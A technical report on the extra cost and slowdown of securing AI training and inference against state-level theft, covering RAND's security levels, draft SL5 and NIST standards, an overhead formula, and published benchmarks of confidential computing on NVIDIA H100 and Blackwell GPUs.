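# Compute and infrastructure overhead of hardened AI training and inference

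## What hardened AI compute is and how its overhead is counted

Hardened AI compute is the hardware, networks and buildings that a company uses to train and run AI models under protection strong enough to stop capable thieves, including the intelligence services of major states. The overhead of hardening is the extra money and time that AI work takes under this protection, compared with the same work on ordinary commercial machines. Encryption slows some kinds of work, secure facilities cost more per hour, machines set aside for secret projects stand idle between jobs, and the buildings take years to plan.

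### How frontier models run

Developers train and run frontier models, the most capable of their time, on accelerators, which are chips that do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The best known accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe the usual layout in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each server holds several accelerators joined by a very fast link such as NVIDIA's NVLink. A second network joins servers across racks into a cluster, which may have tens of thousands of accelerators. Storage, management machines and the gateway to outside networks sit in separate zones.

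Training runs for weeks or months. The accelerators divide the work, and after each step they exchange gradients, the corrections each has computed to the model's numbers, before continuing. One slow link can therefore hold up every chip waiting on it. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in these data centers fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed server can halt a multi-week run, so training software has to save its progress often. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the accelerator works through the model's numbers and a cache of the text so far, which makes heavy demands on memory.

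Much of this hardware is in shared clouds, where the provider pools its machines among many customers and scheduling software packs their jobs together, sometimes splitting a single accelerator between them. The aim is high utilization, the share of available GPU-hours that does useful work (a GPU-hour is one accelerator used for one hour). Sharing does much to keep computing cheap, but it also means that different customers' jobs run on the same equipment. Guo and Tomlinson list the resulting security problems: data leaking between customers through uncleared memory, programs breaking out of their virtual machines, and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as timing or power draw.

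### Model weights and the reasons to steal them

Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), the American research organization, cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. He needs the architecture, the model's basic structure, but RAND notes that he might infer it from the weights. He can also remove the developer's safety training, as Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, pointed out in a talk on protecting data centers.

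A model that can do AI research would speed up that research for whichever country holds it. Thiergart argued that two rival states close to parity would each have strong reason to sabotage the other's systems as well as copy them. Protection against a state therefore has to cover tampering and disruption as well as theft, which adds to its cost.

How much equipment needs protection depends on what the company wants to keep secret. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, which RAND regards as a help to the defender because a file that large is hard to copy unnoticed. A training method can fit in a few lines of code. RAND's 2026 follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, points out that this knowledge is spread over source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. A company that protects only its weights can harden just the machines that hold them. To protect its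 methods too, it also has to harden the research clusters and much of the office network, which adds overhead to far more GPU-hours.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of hardened AI compute now uses the security levels (SLs) from RAND's 2024 report. Each level describes the protection a system needs against a certain class of attacker and includes everything in the levels below it. RAND set a benchmark for each level after interviewing about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

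| Level | Attackers a system should withstand | Measures in RAND's benchmark that affect computing |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Storage with an ordinary cloud provider; best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professionals who make moderate, opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Dedicated devices for weights; access only through narrow software interfaces |
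| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks for stored weights; inference that always takes the same time |

The first two rows cover ordinary commercial practice. RAND describes SL1 as largely what a company gets by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and SL2 as industry best practice applied without gaps. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and expects that data centers may need a different layout. Confidential computing, which first appears at this level, is a hardware mode that keeps data and weights encrypted outside the chip and hidden from the machine's operator.

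RAND offers the benchmarks as information for security teams, not as a compliance standard. Its experts agreed much less about the top of the scale than about the bottom. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They disagreed most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity, so uncertainty about overhead has been part of the framework from the start. Limits on output rates caused heated argument. Some experts considered them cheap and very effective, while others considered them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work.

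In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. In May 2025 Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. No company publishes its level, so this estimate is an informed guess, and it is now old.

### Ordinary practice and the two drafts

TS 104 033, published in 2026 by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, is a fair example of good commercial security. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) summarizes its requirements. Users get only the access they need, nobody may log in remotely to a root-level account, machines check their own software at startup, and each customer has separate encryption keys. Customers may share accelerators, but the accelerators should isolate them from each other. Internet connections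 are also allowed.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts from very different assumptions. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, written for the SL5 Task Force, a private group founded a year earlier and housed at a non-profit organization. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group aims to give American AI companies the option of SL5, which they could activate within three to six months of deciding to. The draft's target for having that option ready is 2028 or 2029. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI are listed as contributors, though a listing does not mean endorsement, according to the acknowledgments. No company is obliged to follow the draft.

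The attacker in the draft is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automated AI research, which gets more value from using the model internally than from serving customers.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the general catalog of security controls that American agencies use, and adds to those controls without replacing them. It covers only measures with long lead times, but these still differ greatly from commercial practice. The draft calls for a network with no outside connection, buildings that follow the rules for rooms holding the most sensitive US intelligence, and a physical cap on how much data can leave the systems that hold model weights. Those systems form an inner zone called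 the weight enclave, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Engineers can't open an interactive session there to try something out, as they could on a commercial cluster.

Overhead depends a good deal on the division between the enclave and the wider SL5 network. The building rules apply to both, but the strictest code rules and the data cap apply only to the enclave, which covers training, inference and fine-tuning of the protected models. Experiments that AI systems design and run go in confined environments outside the enclave. The design supports development, training and internal use, and it has no clear place for serving the public. In 2025 Thiergart listed whether inference could continue at all at SL5 as an open problem.

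NIST's draft Special Publication 800-239 is closer to commercial practice. Guo and Tomlinson released it in July 2026, with comments open until September 25, in response to the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. They compare AI data centers with scientific supercomputers and list the threats that differ. To address these threats, they suggest continuous checks on every user and device, hardware that verifies its own firmware, confidential computing, fuller logging, and human approval for critical actions. Most of these are stricter versions of what a careful cloud operator already does. Guo and Tomlinson name no particular attacker to design against, and they mention rate limits on incoming and outgoing data only as a possibility for some high-security sites. They leave buildings, power and cooling, supply chain, and staff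 to separate work.

The draft is voluntary for private companies. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, notes that earlier NIST publications were incorporated into federal contracts and that this one may be too. Guo and Tomlinson observe that established standards for AI data center security do not yet exist, so anyone who prices "hardened" compute has to say which measures the word covers.

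### The four kinds of overhead and the formula

Hardening raises cost in four ways. Chips run slower, because they spend time on encryption or wait for data that has to pass through it. GPU-hours become dearer, because someone must pay for guards, shielding, separate staff and smaller scale. Capacity stands idle, because a dedicated cluster, one reserved for a single user or security level, cannot lend its spare machines to others. And work starts later. The first three can go into one number, the overhead factor:

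**overhead factor = P × S × U**

P is the price of a GPU-hour on the hardened system divided by its price on the ordinary one. S is a job's running time with the security measure divided by its running time without the measure. U is utilization in the shared pool divided by utilization in the isolated one, so it exceeds 1 when the isolated machines are less busy. A factor of 1.10 means a unit of useful work costs 10% more.

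The formula follows from a simple account of cost. A job that needs a certain number of GPU-hours costs that number times the hourly price. If the owner also pays for hours when nothing runs, each useful hour has to carry its share of the empty ones, so the cost is price times running time divided by utilization. Dividing the hardened cost by the ordinary cost gives the three ratios. An example with invented figures:

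| | Shared cloud | Isolated cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per available GPU-hour | $2.00 | $2.40 | P = 1.20 |
| GPU-hours to finish the job | 1,000 | 1,050 | S = 1.05 |
| Utilization | 80% | 60% | U = 1.33 |
| Cost of the job, idle time included | $2,500 | $4,200 | 1.68 |

The three increases of 20%, 5% and 33% add up to 58%, but the total overhead is 68% because the higher price also applies to the extra hours and the idle hours. The difference is small when the increases are small. For example, 2%, 3% and 5% add up to 10% and compound to 10.3%. Idle capacity is the largest of the three increases at 33%, while the chips' own performance loss adds only 5%.

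Published measurements often give lost throughput (work done per second) instead of added running time, so calculating S from them requires a conversion. A system that loses 5% of its throughput takes 1/0.95, or about 1.053, times as long. One that loses 20% takes 1.25 times as long.

### Where double counting creeps in

P and U have to be based on the same kind of price. The example uses the price of an available hour, which the owner or the holder of a long reservation pays whether or not the machine is busy. A cloud customer who pays only for the hours used is already charged for idle machines, because the provider spreads their cost over its rates. In the example, recovering the cost of idle time would take $2.50 per used hour in the shared cloud and $4.00 in the isolated cluster, a ratio of 1.60. That ratio already includes the 1.33 for idle capacity, so multiplying by U again would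 give an overhead factor of 2.24 instead of the correct 1.68. For hardware billed by use, U should therefore be 1, unless the customer reserves machines and leaves some of them unused.

The same delay can also end up in both S and U. Monitoring software may record a chip as underused while it waits for encrypted data, but that wait already lengthens the job, so it belongs in S. U should cover only the hours when the machine has no job to run.

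### Delay, fixed costs and scale

The formula leaves out delay, which is counted separately in months. Converting delay to dollars would require guessing what a month's lead is worth to a developer, and reasonable people differ so much on this that the guess would outweigh the measured parts. Some delays are very long. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in accelerators take years to develop and that buyers have to press chip makers for them while the design is still open. If a company has already bought chips that sit idle until a secure building opens, the idle hours are a money cost and belong in U, while the later start still counts in months.

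The overhead from the three factors grows in proportion to compute, so a 5% slowdown takes 5% more GPU-hours whether a company runs a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. Other costs stay much the same at any size, such as the design of an isolated network, the system for testing and signing code, and a team that attacks the company's own defenses to find holes. If these came to $50 million a year, they would add 10 percentage points to the overhead of a developer whose ordinary compute bill is $500 million, and half a point for one that spends $10 billion. The cost of buildings falls in between, since a company pays for them site by site.

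The share of work that moves to hardened machines changes the result just as much. If the developer in the example isolates a quarter of its computing, measured by its previous cost, and leaves the rest in the shared cloud, its total bill rises by 17% instead of 68%.

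## Confidential computing on GPUs: the slowdown in inference

Confidential computing makes jobs take longer, so its overhead belongs in S, the running-time ratio in the overhead factor. Published losses of inference throughput range from unmeasurable to almost half. Most of that variation comes from differences in serving software and workload, and much less comes from the encryption hardware.

### How a confidential server handles a request

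Confidential computing on a GPU requires a processor (CPU) that can run a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area enforced by the hardware. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Each encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, so the operator's software, including the hypervisor that starts and stops virtual machines, can't read it. NVIDIA first extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and carried it over to Blackwell (B200 and B300).

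The server has to prove its state before it receives any secrets. According to the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU starts only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU then agree on a shared encryption key. After that, attestation verifies the GPU's identity and what it is running.

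*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) traces attestation on an H100. Each GPU has a unique secret key burned into the chip at the factory. The GPU derives a signing key from this key and its firmware, then uses it to sign a report of 64 measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings. A program in the virtual machine traces the signature back to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with an NVIDIA service whether it has withdrawn any certificate, and compares the fingerprints with NVIDIA's list of correct values. If everything matches, programs may run on the GPU, and the model's owner can send the key that decrypts the weights. A site with no outside connection would need its own copies of those NVIDIA services.

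According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a 2026 post with the company's own benchmarks, attestation normally happens once at startup and adds no delay to individual requests. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The prompt arrives over an ordinary encrypted network connection. Software inside the protected virtual machine decrypts it and splits it into tokens.
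2. The CPU passes the tokens to the GPU. The GPU may not read the virtual machine's private memory, so the CPU encrypts the tokens and puts them in a bounce buffer, a region that anyone on the machine can read but that holds only encrypted data. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected part of its own memory. Model weights take the same route when the server loads them.
3. The CPU sends the GPU a series of commands, each of which starts one small program, such as a matrix multiplication. In confidential mode these commands also travel through an encrypted channel.
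4. The GPU computes on unencrypted data inside its own package, at its normal speed. If the model is spread over several GPUs, they exchange intermediate results over NVLink. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic and Hopper GPUs do not.
5. The GPU encrypts the new token and returns it through the bounce buffer. The CPU decrypts it and starts work on the next one.

The commands, the computing and the return copy repeat for every token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 rounds. A small fixed delay in each round can therefore add more time than encrypting the few bytes of data per token.

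### What confidential mode hides, and from whom

Confidential mode protects the contents of the virtual machine and the GPU from the cloud provider's administrators, the hypervisor, other customers, and the management controller that technicians use to service the machine remotely. It also protects against someone who attaches a recording device to the PCIe link between CPU and GPU.

Gu and colleagues tested part of this by reading an H100's control registers from the host computer. In normal mode 7.94% of the fields returned values, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what those 1,042 fields do. They also found leaks in the command channel. The GPU and driver encrypt the content of commands but leave much of the metadata readable, so an attacker who controls the host can follow the pattern of activity and might repeat, reorder or drop commands.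 The duration of large transfers can also reveal their size. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommend encrypting the metadata and either making transfers take constant time or adding random noise to the timing.

Confidential computing protects a virtual machine only from attackers outside it. The serving software inside handles the weights unencrypted, and Gu and colleagues note that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has in effect broken into the GPU as well. Confidential computing also doesn't stop an operator from switching the machine off or cutting its network, since the threat model excludes attacks on availability. A developer that uses it therefore has fewer people and programs to trust, but still has to secure its own serving code and control who can change it.

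Sophisticated physical attacks are the largest omission. Nertney and Mandakolathur count "basic" physical attacks, such as a device on the PCIe or memory bus, as within the protection, and "sophisticated" ones, such as opening the chip package to probe the GPU's memory, as outside it. But the CPU maker, not NVIDIA, encrypts the traffic on the main memory bus, and CPU makers set different limits on which physical attacks they cover.

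In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between the processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data yields the same encrypted text. This let the researchers build a dictionary for decoding predictable data, which they used to extract private signing keys. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also breaks attestation for NVIDIA GPUs, because the GPU's chain of trust begins in the CPU's protected virtual machine. Intel (2025) replied that such physical attacks remain out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD said it planned no mitigation, that nobody had seen the attack in the wild, and that software countermeasures would probably be expensive. NVIDIA's promise about memory buses thus depends on processors whose makers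 exclude this attack, so a developer worried about attacks by states still has to protect the servers physically.

Full confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, which engineers use to make models run faster, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The counters could reveal what a program is doing. NVIDIA provides a separate development mode that keeps both the encryption and the counters on.

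### The cost of a single command

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Both work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in a low figure, but their design is careful. They used one server with an Intel processor and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each test with confidential mode on and off, using the same GPUs, disks and model files. The only differences were the GPU's confidential setting and whether the virtual machine ran under Intel's TDX protection. They restarted the machine between runs because leftover state from an earlier job could distort the next one. One early run without a restart showed a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%.

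Both sides of the comparison ran in a virtual machine, so the results exclude the virtual machine's overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that overhead as 1.8–5.4% for inference on Intel processors without a GPU. The overhead may well be different on GPUs, but a developer that now runs its models directly on the hardware should expect some extra slowdown from the virtual machine.

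Asad and Grunseid first wrote a small test program without serving software. Sending one command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, so encrypting the command channel added about 12 microseconds. Waiting for the GPU to finish a piece of work took practically the same time in both modes. The added time rose to about 31 microseconds per command when all eight GPUs belonged to one confidential group, so Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds as a minimum.

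They then combined such commands to imitate one decoding step, which produces the next token for each request. The imitation had 36 layers and about 181 commands, with eight requests in the batch. When the CPU sent the commands one by one, a step took 2,644 microseconds in normal mode and 6,358 in confidential mode, 2.41 times as long. NVIDIA's software can also record a series of commands as a "CUDA graph" and start them with a single launch. Launched this way, the step took 2,500 microseconds in normal mode and 2,589 in confidential mode, a ratio of 1.04. The GPU did the same arithmetic in all four cases, so the large slowdown came almost entirely from launching the commands.

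Production software does not bundle this completely. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, the recorded graph breaks at every attention layer, and about 185 commands per step remain. At 12 microseconds each, the expected delay is:

**185 commands × 12 microseconds = 2,220 microseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds per step**

To test this, Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in vLLM on one B200. Each step produced eight tokens, one for each request in the batch. Normal mode produced 1,772 tokens per second, or one step every 4.51 milliseconds. Confidential mode produced 1,179 tokens per second, or one step every 6.79 milliseconds. The difference is 2.28 milliseconds, very close to the calculated delay.

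That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count of 185 was itself calculated from the measured delay. The imitation step also fits the rule less well. At 12 microseconds each, its 181 commands would have added about 2.2 milliseconds, but they added 3.7, or roughly 20 microseconds per command. The number of commands clearly drives the delay, but 12 microseconds per command does not predict it in every case.

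The delay per step does not grow with the number of requests in the batch. In the vLLM test it was half the length of a normal step, so S was 1.50. Larger batches make each step longer, so Asad and Grunseid project that the delay would fall towards 15% of a normal step at the batch sizes companies use in production. That corresponds to a normal step of about 15 milliseconds.

### Stock software and the patches

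A second delay on a single GPU comes from the way serving programs read back each new token. Normally the program copies the token to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step, so the copy adds no delay. In confidential mode the copy goes through the bounce buffer, and the program has to wait for it to finish, which leaves the GPU idle.

Asad and Grunseid measured this by running Qwen3-8B on one B200 with the standard release of SGLang, another open-source serving program. Throughput fell by 34.4% with 16 simultaneous requests, 34.6% with 32, and 38.9% with 64. At 64 requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74% and drew 543 watts instead of 687. Larger batches did not reduce this loss, although they do reduce the relative effect of the command delay. Measured by running time, S was between 1.52 and 1.64.

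A model that never overlaps the two kinds of work provides a test of this explanation. Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, needs the result of one step before it can begin the next, so SGLang turns overlapping off in both modes. With no overlap to lose, the model ran only 1.7–2.8% slower in confidential mode, without the patches for the waiting problem.

The main patch moves the copy to a separate worker thread, so the program can keep launching work during the copy. Another removes a request for a special type of memory that confidential virtual machines on this system don't support. A third replaces a timer that some software uses to find the fastest version of an operation. Confidential mode disables precise timers because an attacker could use them to infer secrets, so the software was choosing based on meaningless times. For runs on several GPUs, Asad and Grunseid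 also rerouted one operation that relies on multicast (sending the same data to many GPUs at once), because confidential mode blocks it.

With the patches, a single B200 running Qwen2.5-72B lost between −0.2% and 0.6% with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, which is within the noise. Across ten other combinations of input and output length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. The difference between these losses and the 34–39% measured without the patches can't all be credited to the patches, because the earlier tests used a different model. Qwen2.5-72B has nine times as many parameters, so its steps take longer and a fixed delay matters less. Better evidence for the patch comes from a single-GPU test in which adding the worker thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching normal mode. Asad and Grunseid don't name the model in that test.

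In June 2026 the released serving programs did not include the worker thread by default, though developers had begun to submit similar changes. A company that only switches on confidential mode may therefore get the poor result. Without the fix, some of these developers had measured losses of 40–87% at high load on other models. A developer with its own serving software would have to make equivalent changes, which is a fixed cost.

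### Encrypted traffic between GPUs

Large models do not fit on one GPU, and on Blackwell the GPUs encrypt everything they exchange over NVLink. Asad and Grunseid measured the effect of this encryption on four B200s. Plain copies between GPUs lost 11–12% of their bandwidth, and transfers carried out by the GPU's computing cores lost about 18%. The delay for a very small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For collective operations, in which all the GPUs combine their results, they report a loss of about 10%, but their bandwidths for the most important of these operations, 185 gigabytes per second without encryption and 156 with it, work out to a loss of nearly 16%.

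How much of this shows up in serving depends on how often the GPUs have to talk. The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters of which about 6 billion are active for any one token. The researchers used tensor parallelism, in which every GPU holds a slice of each layer and the GPUs combine their partial results after each one. When the model reads the prompt, it processes all the prompt's tokens together and sends a great deal of data over NVLink. When it writes the answer, it sends the data for one token per request at a time, and the transfer mostly hides behind the time the GPU spends reading its own memory. A long answer therefore spreads the expensive first phase over more tokens. With 1,024 tokens of input and 32 simultaneous requests on eight GPUs, the results were:

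| Output length (tokens) | Normal mode (tokens per second) | Confidential mode (tokens per second) | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% |

Each row is a single run, and Asad and Grunseid put the noise at about two percentage points. The last row is probably too favorable. In another series of runs, the same setting lost 4.8%. When they repeated that setting five times in each mode, in two separate sessions, the median losses were 3.6% and 2.8%. About 3% is a better estimate for long answers on eight GPUs.

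Running the same model on four GPUs instead of eight cut the loss to 1.5%, because fewer GPUs took part in each exchange. Four GPUs also delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so an operator who wants cheap tokens would probably choose four for this model even without encryption. This makes 1.5% a realistic figure.

Load and prompt length matter as well. With up to eight simultaneous requests the loss on eight GPUs was too small to measure, and it rose to 5.4% at 64 and 128. For long prompts the result depended on how the researchers divided the model, in tests that used short answers of 256 tokens and turned overlapping off:

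- MiniMax-M2.7, with its attention layers split between two GPUs, lost 9.0% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 14.5% with prompts of about 32,000.
- Qwen3.5-397B, with no such split, lost 11.1% at the shorter length and 1.9% at the longer one.

With overlapping enabled and answers of 2,048 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 showed no measurable performance loss at the longer prompt length. Asad and Grunseid advise operators to split attention over no more GPUs than a model needs. Training relies much more heavily than inference on the links between GPUs, and it loses more performance.

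Confidential mode did not increase the GPUs' power draw. It used 700 megabytes of a B200's roughly 183 gigabytes of memory, so it hardly reduces the size of model that fits on a GPU.

### Measurements by other groups

NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs, the successor to the B200, with patched versions of SGLang and FlashInfer, a library of fast GPU operations. With 1,024-token prompts and answers, confidential mode reduced throughput by 2.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests. With 8,192-token prompts and answers of the same length as before, the reduction was 1.0% to 3.6%. NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings reached that, and the average loss across all of them was 3.9%. These results are still close to those of Asad and Grunseid.

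Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of the Mozilla company Anonym, report higher figures in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Using one H100 on Google's cloud, they measured throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They divided the difference by the confidential throughput, so the gaps are added running time, and S is 1.18 and 1.21. As shares of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The larger model also reached its limit sooner, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. They advise operators to reserve 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point.

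They also found that users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token, but this mostly reflects time spent in a queue. They sent Mistral-7B 10 requests per second, although their own load test showed that the server could finish only about 1.5. Requests waited about 280 seconds for the first token in normal mode and 341 in confidential mode, both far too long for a chat service. Their speeds and times imply answers of roughly 1,000 tokens, so short answers don't explain the lost throughput either. They name no serving software and did not profile the GPU, so the cause is unknown. They had also turned off Secure Boot, one of the checks a fully protected machine would run.

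Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found much smaller losses on the same generation of GPU. They ran Llama2 7B in vLLM on H100 machines rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, with and without confidential mode. The loss was between 4.4% and 7.5% and shrank as batches and prompts grew. Intel, which makes one of the two CPU technologies involved, gave the project money and hardware, although the H100 machines had AMD processors.

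*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gave the first widely comparable figures, reporting a performance loss below 7% for most typical queries. The lead authors work at Phala Network, whose business is confidential computing, and io.net, which employs one of the authors, helped to fund the work. On an H100, Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.9% when it handled one request at a time and 3.2% when it handled as many as it could. An H200 lost up to 8.8%. The largest model tested, with 70 billion parameters, showed almost no loss on the H100, but it produced only about 2.5 tokens per second there, so each step was long enough to make a delay of a few milliseconds negligible.

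*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a server that keeps switching models. One H100 served three models of 16 to 27 gigabytes but could hold only one at a time. Throughput was 31–41% lower in confidential mode (equivalently, 45–70% higher in normal mode). The server answered 70% of requests within a 40-second deadline in normal mode and 50% in confidential mode. Nearly all the difference came from moving encrypted weights onto the GPU. Once loaded, the models ran at the same speed in both modes.

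| Measured by | GPU | Workload | Throughput lost | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, released SGLang | 34–39% | 1.52–1.64 |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | Mostly under 1% | About 1.01 |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched, long answers | About 3% | 1.03 |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched, long answers | 1.5% | 1.02 |
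| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% | 1.01–1.08 |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Two models, overloaded server | 15.0–17.5% | 1.18–1.21 |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B, vLLM | 4.4–7.5% | 1.05–1.08 |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200 | 8 to 70 billion parameters, vLLM | 0–8.8% | 1.00–1.10 |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models in rotation | 31–41% | 1.45–1.70 |

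### Why the figures differ

The widest gaps between measured slowdowns come from software. Confidential mode slows a program considerably if it sends many small commands or waits for each copy. Serving programs differ a lot in both respects, so two teams can get very different results from the same GPU. This may explain the gap between the ETH Zurich figures and those of Wang and colleagues, but it is impossible to tell without knowing the serving software.

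On a single GPU, most of the slowdown is a fixed delay per step, so it is proportionally largest for small models that serve few requests at a time. This delay affects frontier models less because they are large and companies run them in big batches. But they also need many GPUs, and the slowdown then depends on the traffic between those GPUs, which grows with load. The slowdown is also larger when prompts are long and answers are short, so a service that classifies documents or makes yes-or-no decisions would be closer to the 14% row than the 1% row.

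Confidential mode slows the loading of data onto the GPU, but this matters only for some operators. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted copies from CPU to GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second at best. One CPU core at a time does the encryption for each GPU, and extra threads did not help. In a direct comparison, copies ran at 3.5 gigabytes per second with confidential mode and 51.6 without it, so 150 gigabytes of weights would take 43 seconds to load instead of 3. The delay is negligible for a server that runs one model for weeks. Slower copying would matter for a research cluster that switches among many models, or for a service that saves the caches of paused conversations in CPU memory and reloads them later. Asad and Grunseid advise against moving such caches off the GPU in confidential mode.

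The Blackwell results all come from companies that sell confidential computing or the chips for it, while the ETH Zurich and Mozilla teams measured only the H100. But Asad and Grunseid published the bad results for standard software alongside the good ones and described their settings in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. For a large model on Blackwell with patched software, ordinary prompts, and answers of at least 1,000 tokens, an S between 1.02 and 1.08 is a reasonable estimate. An operator with unpatched software should plan for an S of 1.2 or higher. None of these tests included the constant-time inference in RAND's SL5 benchmark.

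Newer hardware may reduce the overhead of the copies. A standard called TDISP lets the CPU treat the GPU as part of the protected environment, so data can move between them over an encrypted link without a bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Blackwell GPUs support it, but the CPU, firmware and drivers must support it too. Asad and Grunseid found in June 2026 that TDISP was not yet shipping on the kind of system they tested. For Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA advertises "near-unencrypted performance" across a rack of 72 GPUs on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page, but gives no measurements.

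## Confidential computing in training and across machines

Confidential computing slows training more than inference because GPUs exchange far more data during training. The SL5 draft puts training inside the weight enclave, so a developer that follows it would have this overhead on its largest training runs as well as on serving.

### What GPUs exchange during a training step

In each training step the model reads a batch of text and predicts the next token at every position (the forward pass). A backward pass then traces the errors through the layers to compute a gradient for every weight, and a short update changes the weights. A large model needs many GPUs, and the data they exchange depends on how the developer divides the work:

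- In data parallelism, every GPU holds a copy of the model and reads different text. The GPUs combine their gradients once per step. The amount of data depends on the size of the model and stays the same for larger batches.
- In tensor parallelism, which splits every layer as in the inference tests, the GPUs combine partial results in both passes, and the data grows with the batch.
- In expert parallelism, the GPUs hold different parts ("experts") of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few experts for any one token. The GPUs send each token's data to the experts that need it.

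Large runs combine these methods. The most common exchange is the all-reduce, in which GPUs sum their numbers and each receives the total.

Training runs forward and backward passes over all the tokens in a batch at once, with no lighter phase like the generation of a long answer in inference. The closest inference result is the short-answer test on eight B200s, which showed a 14% loss.

### Training on eight B200s

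Asad and Grunseid trained two models of their own on the eight-GPU server from their inference tests, using Megatron, NVIDIA's library for training large models. They measured the time per step with confidential mode off and on:

| Model | Arithmetic | Division of work | Normal step | Confidential step | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion parameters | 16-bit | Tensor parallelism | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 1.13 |
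| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion | Not separately listed | Expert parallelism | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 1.11 |
| Dense, 41 billion parameters | 8-bit | Tensor parallelism | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 1.24 |

They call the 10–13% in the first two rows a hardware floor. Software patches removed most of the inference overhead because it came from launching commands and waiting for copies. In training, they attribute all the extra time to encrypted NVLink traffic, which adds a roughly constant delay per byte. Under tensor parallelism, a larger batch doesn't reduce the percentage overhead, because the encrypted traffic grows along with the arithmetic. GPU computation and memory ran at full speed, and utilization was the same in both modes.

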